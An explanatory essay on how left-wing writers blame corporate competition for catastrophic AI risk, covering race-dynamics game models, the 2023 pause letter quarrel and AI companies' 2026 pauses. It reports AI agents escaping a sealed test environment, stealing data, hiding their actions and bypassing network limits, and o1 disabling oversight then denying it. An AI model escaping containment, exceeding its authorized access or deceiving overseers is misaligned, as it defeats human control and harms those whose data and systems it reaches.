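# Progressive and anti-corporate framings of catastrophic AI risk

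## What the framing claims and where it came from

Since about 2023, some writers, politicians and campaigners on the left have blamed corporate power for the danger of an AI catastrophe, up to human extinction. They argue that a handful of companies, driven by profit, are racing to build machines that nobody knows how to control, and that the public has no say. This framing combines two lines of criticism that used to have separate audiences. Warnings about extinction came mostly from computer scientists, philosophers and people inside the AI industry. Attacks on technology companies came from unions, civil-rights groups and left-wing magazines, where many people dismissed the extinction warnings as fantasy or advertising. Most of the material is American, and "progressive" here has its American meaning of the left wing of politics, which favors labor, redistribution and public control of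 business.

### An example from Common Dreams

*Progressives Must Confront AI*, an essay that the left-wing news site Common Dreams ran in late summer 2026, has all the usual parts of this framing. The writer has spent a lifetime in movements against war, racism and colonialism, and admits to having once ranked AI below those causes. Then AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a sealed test environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reached the internet and stole data from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The writer says this made an abstract worry concrete.

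*We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat*, a shorter column in The Progressive from September 9, 2026, shares several sentences with the essay almost word for word. The Bucks County Beacon, a Pennsylvania news site, reprinted the column under the names of Marc Rosenthal and Julie Derwinski, so one or both of them probably wrote the essay too.

In *Framing*, Robert Entman (1993) gave communication scholars a standard way to analyze such texts. He proposed that to frame something is to select some aspects of reality and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. A text need not contain all four, but the Common Dreams essay does.

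The writer calls the "uncontrolled race to build increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" the most urgent threat humanity faces, and describes three dangers. AI systems may pursue their assigned goals by methods their makers did not foresee, which researchers call the alignment problem. Criminals, terrorists or governments may use a perfectly obedient system to do harm. And companies may build machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, with no assurance that anyone could control them.

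The writer attributes the risk to companies whose decisions are "driven by competition, private ownership, and profit". The moral objection is that these firms are not democratic institutions, yet they are reorganizing work, information and politics without the consent of the people affected. The proposed remedies are licenses for training large systems, outside inspection, legal liability, and a moratorium on new data centers and chips for the largest models until developers meet binding standards. The writer also wants development to pause where a company cannot demonstrate safety, and calls on unions, climate organizations, peace movements and civil-rights groups to campaign for these measures.

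The weakest part of the framing is the link it draws between the danger and the profit motive. Competition for profit explains why companies hurry, but not why a system that has learned its own patterns from data might behave in ways nobody intended, or why a terrorist would want one. The writer also grants that an obedient AI would be as dangerous in the hands of a dictator or a military command as in those of a corporation. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier urges reformers to keep the two kinds of problem apart. He favors making AI companies pay their energy and environmental costs, taxing and redistributing their profits, and enforcing antitrust law, but he treats these as answers to faults of capitalism that AI makes worse. The strength of the objection depends on how much of the danger comes from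 haste. If careful developers could make the systems safe given enough time, then competition that takes away that time is a real cause of the danger, but if nobody could, a slower and publicly owned laboratory would run into the same trouble.

The framing also changes with its audience. The essay calls on the left to act, lists human extinction among the dangers, and cites the use of AI targeting in Gaza. The column, which a news service distributed to general newspapers, mentions neither extinction nor Gaza and addresses its demands to "people of all political persuasions". Its list of conditions for lifting the moratorium also leaves out labor standards, which the essay includes.

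Other Common Dreams contributors see the danger differently. *Can AI's Threat Awaken Humanity in Time?* blames competition itself, between people and nations as well as firms, and compares it to a "global suicide pact". It argues that AI has no purposes of its own, so whether machines will turn on people is the wrong question. A third contributor argues nearly the opposite of the first, that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gain from warning about extinction because the warnings let them present their own products as humanity's salvation.

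### Four terms

Much of the quarrel turns on words that speakers use loosely.

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the risk that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction, or harm on that scale. An epidemic engineered with AI's help would count even if most people survived it. To suggest that this could happen, the Common Dreams writer cites an experiment in which scientists used generative AI to design complete viral genomes, sixteen of which became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. These viruses do not infect people, so the experiment is evidence only about the method, and how far that method is from producing a human pathogen is disputed.

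*Extinction risk*, the risk that humanity dies out, is one part of catastrophic risk. Garrison Lovely's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes the usual illustration, from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in which the builder of a hydroelectric dam has nothing against ants but drowns them if there is an anthill in the valley. An AI would not need malice to kill everyone, only a goal and enough power to pursue it regardless of what people wanted. "Existential risk" is broader because it also covers permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never again decide anything important. Surveys often combine the two. Lovely cites one from 2022 in which nearly half of the machine-learning researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of "human extinction or [a] similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the figure does not show how many had extinction in mind.

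*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, illustrates it with HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which rebels against its human masters. The OpenAI escape was a partial and temporary case. According to Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), the agents went online against explicit human directions and tried to hide what they had done; OpenAI later contained them.

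*Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A single system that could outdo the best chemist at chemistry, the best general at strategy and the best advocate at persuasion would qualify, unlike a program that can only beat grandmasters at chess. Sanders uses a stricter definition. At a September 2026 meeting covered in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), he described superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and able to operate "independently beyond our control". The difference matters for anyone who wants a ban, because his definition already includes the danger. Under the ordinary definition a superintelligence might turn out to be safe, so a ban needs an argument that it would not be.

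### AI safety, AI ethics and the quarrel of 2023

The people who study what can go wrong with AI fall roughly into two communities. *AI safety* is the one concerned mainly with catastrophic risk. Its researchers work on alignment, and they test new models for dangerous abilities and for deception. In one such test in late 2024, as a student columnist recalls in The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable a mechanism for overseeing it and, when researchers asked, denied having done so 99 percent of the time. (The attempts themselves were rare, about one run in twenty, in a scenario that testers had built to provoke them.)

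*AI ethics* focuses mainly on discrimination, surveillance, labor exploitation and other present harms. In a typical case, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit, after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* describes how activists rallied around him. Lovely writes that this community fears society will hand too much responsibility to systems that are biased and brittle and that make things up. The remedies the community explores are model accountability, algorithmic transparency and fairness in machine learning.

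The field of AI ethics had its own case against AI companies, which did not depend on superintelligence. The AI Now Institute, a research group that has long criticized the industry, argues that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech", and cites the small number of firms that dominate the market as evidence. People on the left therefore commonly blamed corporations for what AI does before anyone blamed them for the risk of extinction.

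The two communities came into open conflict in the spring of 2023. In March, days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, but no laboratory paused.

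Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the letter within days. It had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models in support. They objected that the letter focused on the imagined powers of future machines and ignored what companies were already doing, which included exploiting workers, taking data without permission, filling the internet with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wrote that responsibility lies with the people who build the systems.

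Then on May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement calling for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the three leading laboratories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it. So did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and Schneier, according to a writer at Notre Dame, who also recalls a "flood of criticism" that the statement was alarmist.

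Entman's four parts help explain why the second text caused so much suspicion. The pause letter assigned some blame. Its drafters described laboratories in an "out-of-control race" and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", phrases that would fit in the Common Dreams essay. The May statement defines a problem and only hints at a remedy. It names no cause and assigns no blame, so the head of an AI company could sign it without committing to anything. Critics in AI ethics who already distrusted the companies could now point to the companies' own names under the warning. Anyone who wanted to tell people on the left that AI might kill them first had to explain those signatures. One explanation, in an anti-corporate framing, is that the executives are right about the danger and are themselves its cause.

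### From Ted Chiang to the US Senate

The comparison between corporations and runaway AI is older than the quarrel, and it began as a way of dismissing fears about AI. In December 2017 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* in BuzzFeed News. He started from a scenario of Elon Musk's, in which an AI assigned to pick strawberries keeps improving itself until it destroys civilization to cover the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that technology companies already pursue a single goal at any cost. He argued that such a machine lacks insight, the ability to notice what it is doing and ask whether it makes sense. People inside corporations have this ability, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. On this reading, entrepreneurs who fear superintelligence are projecting the behavior of their own companies onto it, and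 corporations are what need restraining.

Lovely accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion from it. His *Can Humanity Survive AI?* was the cover story of the winter 2024 issue of the socialist magazine Jacobin. He spent five months on it and spoke or corresponded with three dozen people, including Bengio, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, and Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, two leading researchers in AI ethics. When left-wing friends tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, Lovely writes, he does not find it "exactly reassuring". He argues that if profit-seeking organizations already override human interests and resist attempts to stop them, we should worry more about a more capable agent that they build for profit. He develops this into a causal argument about competition. He also argues that the feud between people worried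 about extinction and people worried about existing harms hides a more meaningful divide between those who want AI to be profitable and those who want it to be humane.

The comparison between corporations and AI is weak evidence in either direction. The fact that companies pursue growth without restraint does not show how an AI system will behave, and Chiang's likening of the two does not prove that fear of machines is only a projection. The comparison gave Lovely an audience, because Jacobin readers who had no view on machine learning had firm views on corporations.

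Over the next two years the argument spread through left-wing media. Columns from Progressive Perspectives, the syndicated opinion service of The Progressive, roughly trace the change. In the autumn of 2025 the AI safety entrepreneur Connor Leahy, in *Draw a red line against AI in nuclear war*, promoted an open letter in which more than 200 prominent signatories called for binding international limits on dangerous uses of AI. A few months later Riki Parikh opened *Why Democrats should be resisting AI* by describing how Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and Jeff Bezos had better seats than the leaders of Congress at Donald Trump's second inauguration. The column by Rosenthal and Derwinski, which presents war, inequality, corporate power and superintelligence as one threat, came out through the same service in September 2026.

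Electoral politics followed a similar course. Late in 2025, after Sanders had appeared at Georgetown University with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to speak about AI's risks, a campaign group declared in Progressive Democrats of America's *Sunday's Town Hall* that AI policy "must become a progressive priority". By September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, were proposing to ban superintelligence. Casar said a few Silicon Valley billionaires were "racing to build technology they admit they can't control". Sanders was still pressing the point in a Senate speech that December, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter in 2023, organized the September meeting at which both men spoke. The program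 also included the presidents of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and of the American Federation of Teachers. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, was on the program too, which suggests that hostility to AI companies extends beyond the left.

### Two questions to test

The first question is whether the framing wins over progressives. They have long believed that corporations sacrifice people to profit, so they can easily accept the framing's cause and moral judgment. The problem is much harder to accept, because it requires believing that AI could become powerful enough to end human control. According to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, most of the left's intellectuals and magazines regard the technology as a machine for guessing the next word. Blaming corporations may help readers overcome that doubt, or readers may accept the blame and still reject the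 catastrophe. Entman himself warned that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influences anyone's thinking. Winning progressives over could also mean several different things, each of which needs its own evidence: that they come to believe in the risk, that they rank it high among the issues they care about (salience), or that they act on it (mobilization), such as by signing a petition or calling a representative.

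The second question is whether the framing alienates people whose first concern is harm happening now, namely researchers in AI ethics and groups that campaign on surveillance, discrimination and work. They also blame the AI companies, which ought to help. But many on the left use "criti-hype" for alarm about AI that exaggerates its power and so helps the companies. To them, a warning of extinction may sound like the industry's own sales talk, even when the speaker is denouncing the industry. In September 2026 one of these campaign groups, the digital-rights organization Fight for the Future, published a statement, *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*, whose title combines suspicion of the executives with acceptance of the danger. The harder of the two questions to answer is whether it speaks for many others or is an exception in a field that still sees extinction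 as a distraction.

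## How competition for profit is said to lead to catastrophe

According to this framing, the first company to build AI that can do most human work will win an enormous prize. Making such a system safe takes time, and a company that takes that time loses ground to rivals that do not. Each company therefore takes less care than it would without competitors, and eventually one releases a system that nobody can control. AI safety researchers call this competitive pressure race dynamics. It does not require anyone to be greedy or reckless, because cautious chief executives face it too.

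### The argument in Jacobin

Lovely (2024) gives the fullest left-wing version of this argument in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, under the heading "Capitalism Makes It Worse". His closing line, "it's capitalism versus humanity", goes much further, suggesting that capitalism causes the danger rather than only worsening it. He never quite chooses between the two claims.

Lovely begins with how much profit is at stake. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by the end of 2023, and its market value grew by nearly $1 trillion in the year after ChatGPT came out. He expects a few companies to take most of the AI market, as happened in software. Replacing workers would be more profitable still. An AI that could do a person's job would need no wages or rest, and its owner could run as many copies as the available computers allowed. In his later book, *Obsolete*, Lovely writes that a tiny group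 of people is "attempting to render us obsolete". According to Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he points out that the AI companies have been candid about this ambition.

Lovely's main example of a company sacrificing care for speed is Google. He says Google panicked when OpenAI's technology appeared in Microsoft's Bing search engine. It declared a "code red", accepted more risk and rushed out a rival chatbot, Bard, over the objections of its own staff, some of whom had called it "a pathological liar". The case fits this step of the argument well, since a rival's move changed how much care Google took. But Bard was only an unreliable chatbot, and executives who accept the risk of embarrassment might behave differently if they believed a release could kill people.

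Investors add to the pressure. A developer at a leading laboratory told Lovely that the people in charge mostly expect AI to make money unnecessary, and seek profit mainly to raise funds. The investors then press for returns. Lovely thinks OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 confirmed this. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a legal duty to humanity instead of to shareholders, fired Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to every OpenAI employee, most of the staff threatened to accept, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. So a nonprofit board could not overrule investors and employees who had billions of dollars at stake. The crisis is weaker evidence about safety, because later reporting that Lovely cites traced the firing to the directors' distrust of Altman, not to an attempt to slow development.

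Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told an interviewer he doubted intentions "particularly matter" under intense competition. He was advising Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, on safety at the time.

Haste alone does not make a system uncontrollable, so Lovely also relies on the claim of AI safety researchers that nobody yet knows how to solve the alignment problem. If that claim is wrong, haste would produce bad products and some serious accidents, but not extinction.

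Profit affects this last step in two ways. Customers will pay more for a system that can act on its own, so companies have a reason to make their products autonomous. Altman told the Financial Times in 2023 that OpenAI would keep making its agents more powerful, citing the business value. A dangerous system would also be hard to turn off if it earned enough money, and Lovely thinks shutting one down might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange.

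### Butterick and competition among AI's customers

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs in lawsuits against AI companies, makes a different argument in *Extinction-level capitalism*, published in mid-2026. He considers literal human extinction "esoteric" and fears the extinction of democracy instead. In his view, AI endangers democracy by working exactly as intended, replacing workers and concentrating wealth. Campaigners who cite the essay to support a warning about loss of control have misread it.

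Butterick's account of competition is still useful here because it concerns the companies that buy AI, which Lovely mostly leaves out. If a firm replaces its lawyers or programmers with a rented AI system, it gets the same work at a much lower cost. But its competitors can rent the same system, as can newcomers with no payroll, and soon everyone is selling the same thing for very little. Butterick calls AI a "poisoned chalice" for these firms. They adopt it anyway because each wants to cut costs before the others do and investors reward them at once. When one technology company laid off 40 percent of its employees and credited AI, its share price rose by nearly 25 percent.

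Lovely predicts that market pressure will lead companies to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, and Butterick's reasoning explains why they would do so even when all of them end up worse off. A society that had handed over most of its skilled work this way would find it harder to withdraw an AI system that misbehaved. This inference goes beyond Butterick's argument, which concerns who owns the systems and barely addresses whether they obey.

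He also distinguishes the new risks that AI creates as a technology, such as hacking, from the existing trends that it amplifies as an instrument of capitalism, such as stagnant wages. Loss of control is a new risk by this division, since no earlier machine could resist correction. Anyone who blames capitalism for loss of control therefore has to show how the pursuit of profit makes that risk more likely.

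### The race as a mathematical model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already turned the intuition about racing into a small mathematical model, a decade before Jacobin's readers met it. The three were writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and they did not mention capitalism. They imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI and described the contest with four quantities:

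- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random from the range between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- Safety, *s*, is how much care the team chooses to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it does not care who wins. At 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
- The number of teams is *n*.

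A team's score is its capability minus its safety, *c* − *s*, because taking care slows a team down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

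In one example, two companies know each other's strength. Company A has a capability of 0.8 and company B has 0.5, so A leads by 0.3. Enmity is 0.5, so each company benefits half as much from the other's success as from its own.

Suppose A chooses a safety level of 0.7, which gives it a score of 0.1. B can beat that score by choosing a safety level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of just under 0.4. If B lets A win, it can expect only 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. So B chooses the lower safety level and wins with a system that is more likely than not to cause a disaster.

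Now suppose A had chosen 0.6. To win, B would have to go below 0.3, for an expected payoff of less than 0.3. Holding back gives it 0.6 × 0.5, which is 0.3, so B has no reason to undercut. A can therefore take care up to the level of 0.6 and no further without losing the race, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. In general the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead of 0.3, the result changes with enmity as follows:

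| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

These percentages follow from invented inputs and are not estimates of any real danger. The example shows that both companies would be better off with an agreement. If B stayed out of the race, A could take complete care and expect 1 instead of 0.6, and B could expect 0.5 instead of 0.3. But the agreement fails unless somebody enforces it, because once A slows down to take complete care, B could break its promise, win with a safety level of almost 0.7, and collect almost 0.7 instead of 0.5.

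Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, is more hopeful. In his unpublished paper *AI races*, he argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety, because all of them would prefer other arrangements. For instance, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on a single matter such as publishing safety research. The example above supports his premise that better bargains exist. The difficulty is in reaching them, which depends on whether each company can check and punish the others.

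### What raises the danger, and what profit changes

In the model, the race always becomes safer when enmity falls or when *µ*, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, rises. More teams usually make it more dangerous. When nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level equal to *µ* divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams. With *µ* and enmity both at 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and three teams each choose about 0.33, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, which is awkward for a movement that wants to break up large companies.

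They also found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) qualified this finding in a later draft paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that in the original model even a tiny advantage guarantees victory, and added luck so that a small lead only improves a team's chances. Teams then gain less by cutting corners, and most races become safer. Teams that learn they are far apart in capability may also compete less, so openness often makes the race safer.

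In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues assumed that the losers' systems can be dangerous too. This raises the risk, because teams that are behind take the least care and every team is tempted to rely on the others' caution. Their version seems closer to the situation in 2026, when several companies have systems that can do serious harm.

Profit enters the model mainly through enmity. This is an inference, since Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as hostility between teams and never connect it with money. A losing company's payoff after a rival succeeds is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If almost the whole market will go to one winner, as Lovely expects, the losers' shareholders are left with almost nothing and enmity is close to 1. The model then gives a company almost the same payoff for losing the race as for a disaster. Shareholders would find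 a fatal disaster much worse than losing their investment, but limited liability makes the two outcomes similar in a company's accounts, since its owners can lose no more than they put in.

Shared ownership can also reduce enmity. By the end of 2023, Google and Amazon had together promised up to $6 billion to Anthropic, according to Lovely, so Google stood to gain something if Anthropic beat Google's own laboratory. Two public laboratories funded by the same government would have little reason to race. Profit probably affects the number of teams as well, because a large expected return attracts money for new competitors. Companies around the world invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022. Lovely compares this with an estimate that only about 400 people were working full-time on AI safety in 2022.

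### Company conduct in 2026

If competition determines how careful companies are, we should expect them to take more care when they have a comfortable lead and less when rivals are close. Anthropic adopted a very similar rule in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped the pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

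This is the best single piece of evidence for the race argument. Former OpenAI employees with a strong interest in safety founded Anthropic, and in 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, praised it in a paper for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that followed ChatGPT. If such a company finds that it cannot promise to stop alone, others are unlikely to make that promise. However, a company can weaken a promise without becoming careless. Anthropic built the new policy around published safety plans and risk reports. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted some outside testing of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

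OpenAI's behavior is harder to fit into the argument. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September an agent got past network restrictions during another run, and OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It then dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

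OpenAI's actions show that competition does not always prevent a company from slowing down. Its rivals did not wait, and Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30 (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). It is too early to know whether OpenAI has fallen behind, so this case has not yet tested the claim that a company that slows down must do so.

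Three things limit what a skeptic can conclude from the pauses. First, OpenAI stopped after its systems had misbehaved in public or in its own tests, while the race argument is about care taken in advance. Second, the first pauses were short, and six days after the large run resumed, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking ability, though in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Third, a company has commercial reasons to hold back an agent that ignores its instructions, since customers would not want it and victims could sue.

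The companies have also said that they would like to slow down together. In July 2026, AI companies endorsed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman had promised OpenAI would match it.

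Companies caught in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe would say all this sincerely, though many on the left will dismiss it as public relations. They would favor a collective slowdown, because everyone gains from it, but would refuse to slow down alone. The step that Anthropic took by itself brings in scrutiny and slows the company little. A step that would slow it more depends on others, and a single large holdout is enough to keep the rest racing. Those others include Mark Zuckerberg, who implied that the industry had no need to slow down, although his own company had delayed a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

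### Governments race too

The first atomic bomb is the strongest counterexample to a theory based on profit, because nobody involved was trying to win market share. Emery and colleagues recall that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the American government to delay while scientists did more calculations. His colleagues found the danger improbable but kept worrying until the first test. The government went ahead, partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb of its own. Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear planner, noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

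In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. In the race model, governments could be more dangerous than companies, because some have seen disaster as preferable to an enemy's triumph. A company's worst commercial outcome is bankruptcy, which corresponds to an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could be higher than 1 between teams that would prefer a disaster to the other's triumph.

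Lovely replies that companies invoke China to avoid regulation. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that a drawback of slowing down was that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Markus Anderljung of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told Lovely this was not a strong enough reason to leave AI unregulated. Lovely also cites an article by Toner and two political scientists, who found that Chinese researchers estimated that their own models were two to three years behind American ones. The three argued that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese developers relied heavily on research published abroad.

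Much of the reply depends on that estimate of the gap, which dates from 2023, so it needs newer figures. The point about lobbying is sound, but a race can be real even if companies profit from talking about it. Lovely's strongest argument is that governments can make treaties, and that strict rules at home would show other countries that a government takes the danger seriously. This is a good argument for regulation whether or not profit has anything to do with the danger.

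### Would a public laboratory do better?

Slowing down helps only if more time leads to more safety. In the original race model, a team that takes complete care never causes a disaster. Suppose instead that with present knowledge nobody can get above a safety level of 0.5. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leading company still chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. A single public laboratory with no rivals would choose 0.5, and the chance would be 50 percent. Competition would account for 20 of the 70 percentage points, and the other 50 would remain under any owner. If complete safety were possible, competition would account for all 70.

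Socialists have two answers to the objection that the remaining danger would persist in a public laboratory. One is that a public body could take as long as it needed to solve the problem, without investors waiting for a product. OpenAI's history does not refute this, because its nonprofit board governed a company that depended on Microsoft's money. The other is that a public body could decide not to build the technology at all. An essay on the left-wing site ZNetwork asks readers to imagine a three-position switch that could let AI development continue, pause it until an independent agency had an acceptable plan, or end it forever. The writer asks whether AI is more like a hammer, whose effects depend on who uses it, or like nuclear and biological weapons, which are bad under any system. Leftists who think it is more like the weapons concede that ownership is not the root of the danger.

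### Can safety be good for business?

Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Meta, took the optimistic view in a debate about AI and extinction, saying, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." Commercial incentives partly support this view. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep a disobedient agent off the market, and a reputation for caution can win customers.

The race model already assumes that a company whose AI causes a disaster receives nothing, so each company has a selfish reason to be safe. Company A in the example would lose everything in a disaster, yet it accepts a 40 percent chance of one because it would lose the race if it chose a higher safety level. Self-interest leads to full safety only if the leader is far ahead or does not much mind losing the race.

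Lovely adds that companies do not bear most of the harm they cause. He compares them with ExxonMobil, which had established by 1977 that its product was warming the planet, but misled the public while raising its own oil platforms to protect them from the rising sea. Butterick observes that popular products can protect an industry from regulation, as they did for car makers and fast-food chains for decades. Both points apply best to damage that is slow or falls on strangers. A sudden catastrophe would kill executives and shareholders along with everyone else. The better explanation of why they would risk it is that each thinks the chance is small and that a rival would take the risk anyway.

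### Sole cause or amplifier

Some writers who blame the companies doubt that profit still drives them. The ZNetwork essayist believes that the heads of the AI companies used to compete for customers and now compete for power. In the essayist's view, each of them thinks that whoever reaches superintelligence first will rule the world, and that only he would rule it well. The essayist infers most of this from interviews with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and offers no direct evidence of what any executive thinks.

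Some of the testimony Lovely collected supports the same conclusion. Google's cofounder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Connor Leahy, the AI safety entrepreneur, described the appeal of the work as a fantasy of becoming either a billionaire emperor or a "doom king". Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who spent years warning that AI could kill everyone, with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Lovely also cites the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the boldest member of a group to act for all of it. Many people came to believe that AI might end humanity, and only the most ambitious and least cautious of them founded companies to build it, a selection that would occur even among people who didn't care about money.

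Profit is not the only cause of catastrophic AI risk. Governments raced to build the atomic bomb without a profit motive, and several founders of AI companies seem to have wanted glory or power, or to keep them from someone worse. The technical problem of controlling AI would exist no matter who owned it.

The claim that profit amplifies the danger holds up much better. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as independent organizations with public-spirited missions, and all three came to depend on very large companies for money. Investors then pressed for returns, the prospect of a market with one winner made losing more damaging, and customers' demand for autonomous agents pushed development toward the systems that are hardest to control. Anthropic's revised policy suggests that this pressure can lead even a company that takes the danger seriously to change its promises, and OpenAI's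 pauses suggest that the pressure does not determine every decision.

Butterick reverses the relation and says that AI amplifies capitalism. Both can be true, and an anti-corporate writer can defend both without claiming that only capitalists could cause extinction. But this more modest position weakens the political conclusion. If profit is one of several sources of enmity, removing it would slow the race without ending it, and rules that bind every developer, public or private, would do more than a change of ownership.

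## Corporate power as a danger in its own right

In the argument about competition, the catastrophe comes from an AI that nobody can control. In another strand of the anti-corporate framing, the AI obeys its owners, and the catastrophe is that a few companies or people gain lasting control over work, information and the state. Whether that counts as an existential risk depends on whether their control would last. People have escaped from monopolies and dictatorships before, so anyone who makes this argument has to explain why they could not do so again.

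### Aligned with whom?

The Common Dreams writer who called on progressives to confront AI raises the alignment problem and asks, "aligned with whom?" The writer thinks a system that perfectly obeys its owner may still be badly misaligned with what humanity needs.

Alignment means that a system acts as somebody intends, and engineers usually mean the developer or the customer. Suppose a warehouse company asks an AI system to identify employees likely to start a union and give them fewer shifts. The system reads employees' messages, predicts accurately, changes the schedule and does nothing its operator did not want. It is safe by the engineers' test, but the Common Dreams writer would consider it dangerous, and a more capable version more so.

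Even if a machine is meant to follow the intentions of "humanity" rather than "the company," somebody has to decide whose wishes count when they conflict, because humanity has no single set of intentions. Writers who ask whose wishes should count therefore soon turn to democracy, and progress in alignment research does little to reassure them.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, offers one way to connect such harms to existential risk. She calls the usual picture decisive risk, in which an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her alternative is accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where many minor emissions add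 up to a major effect.

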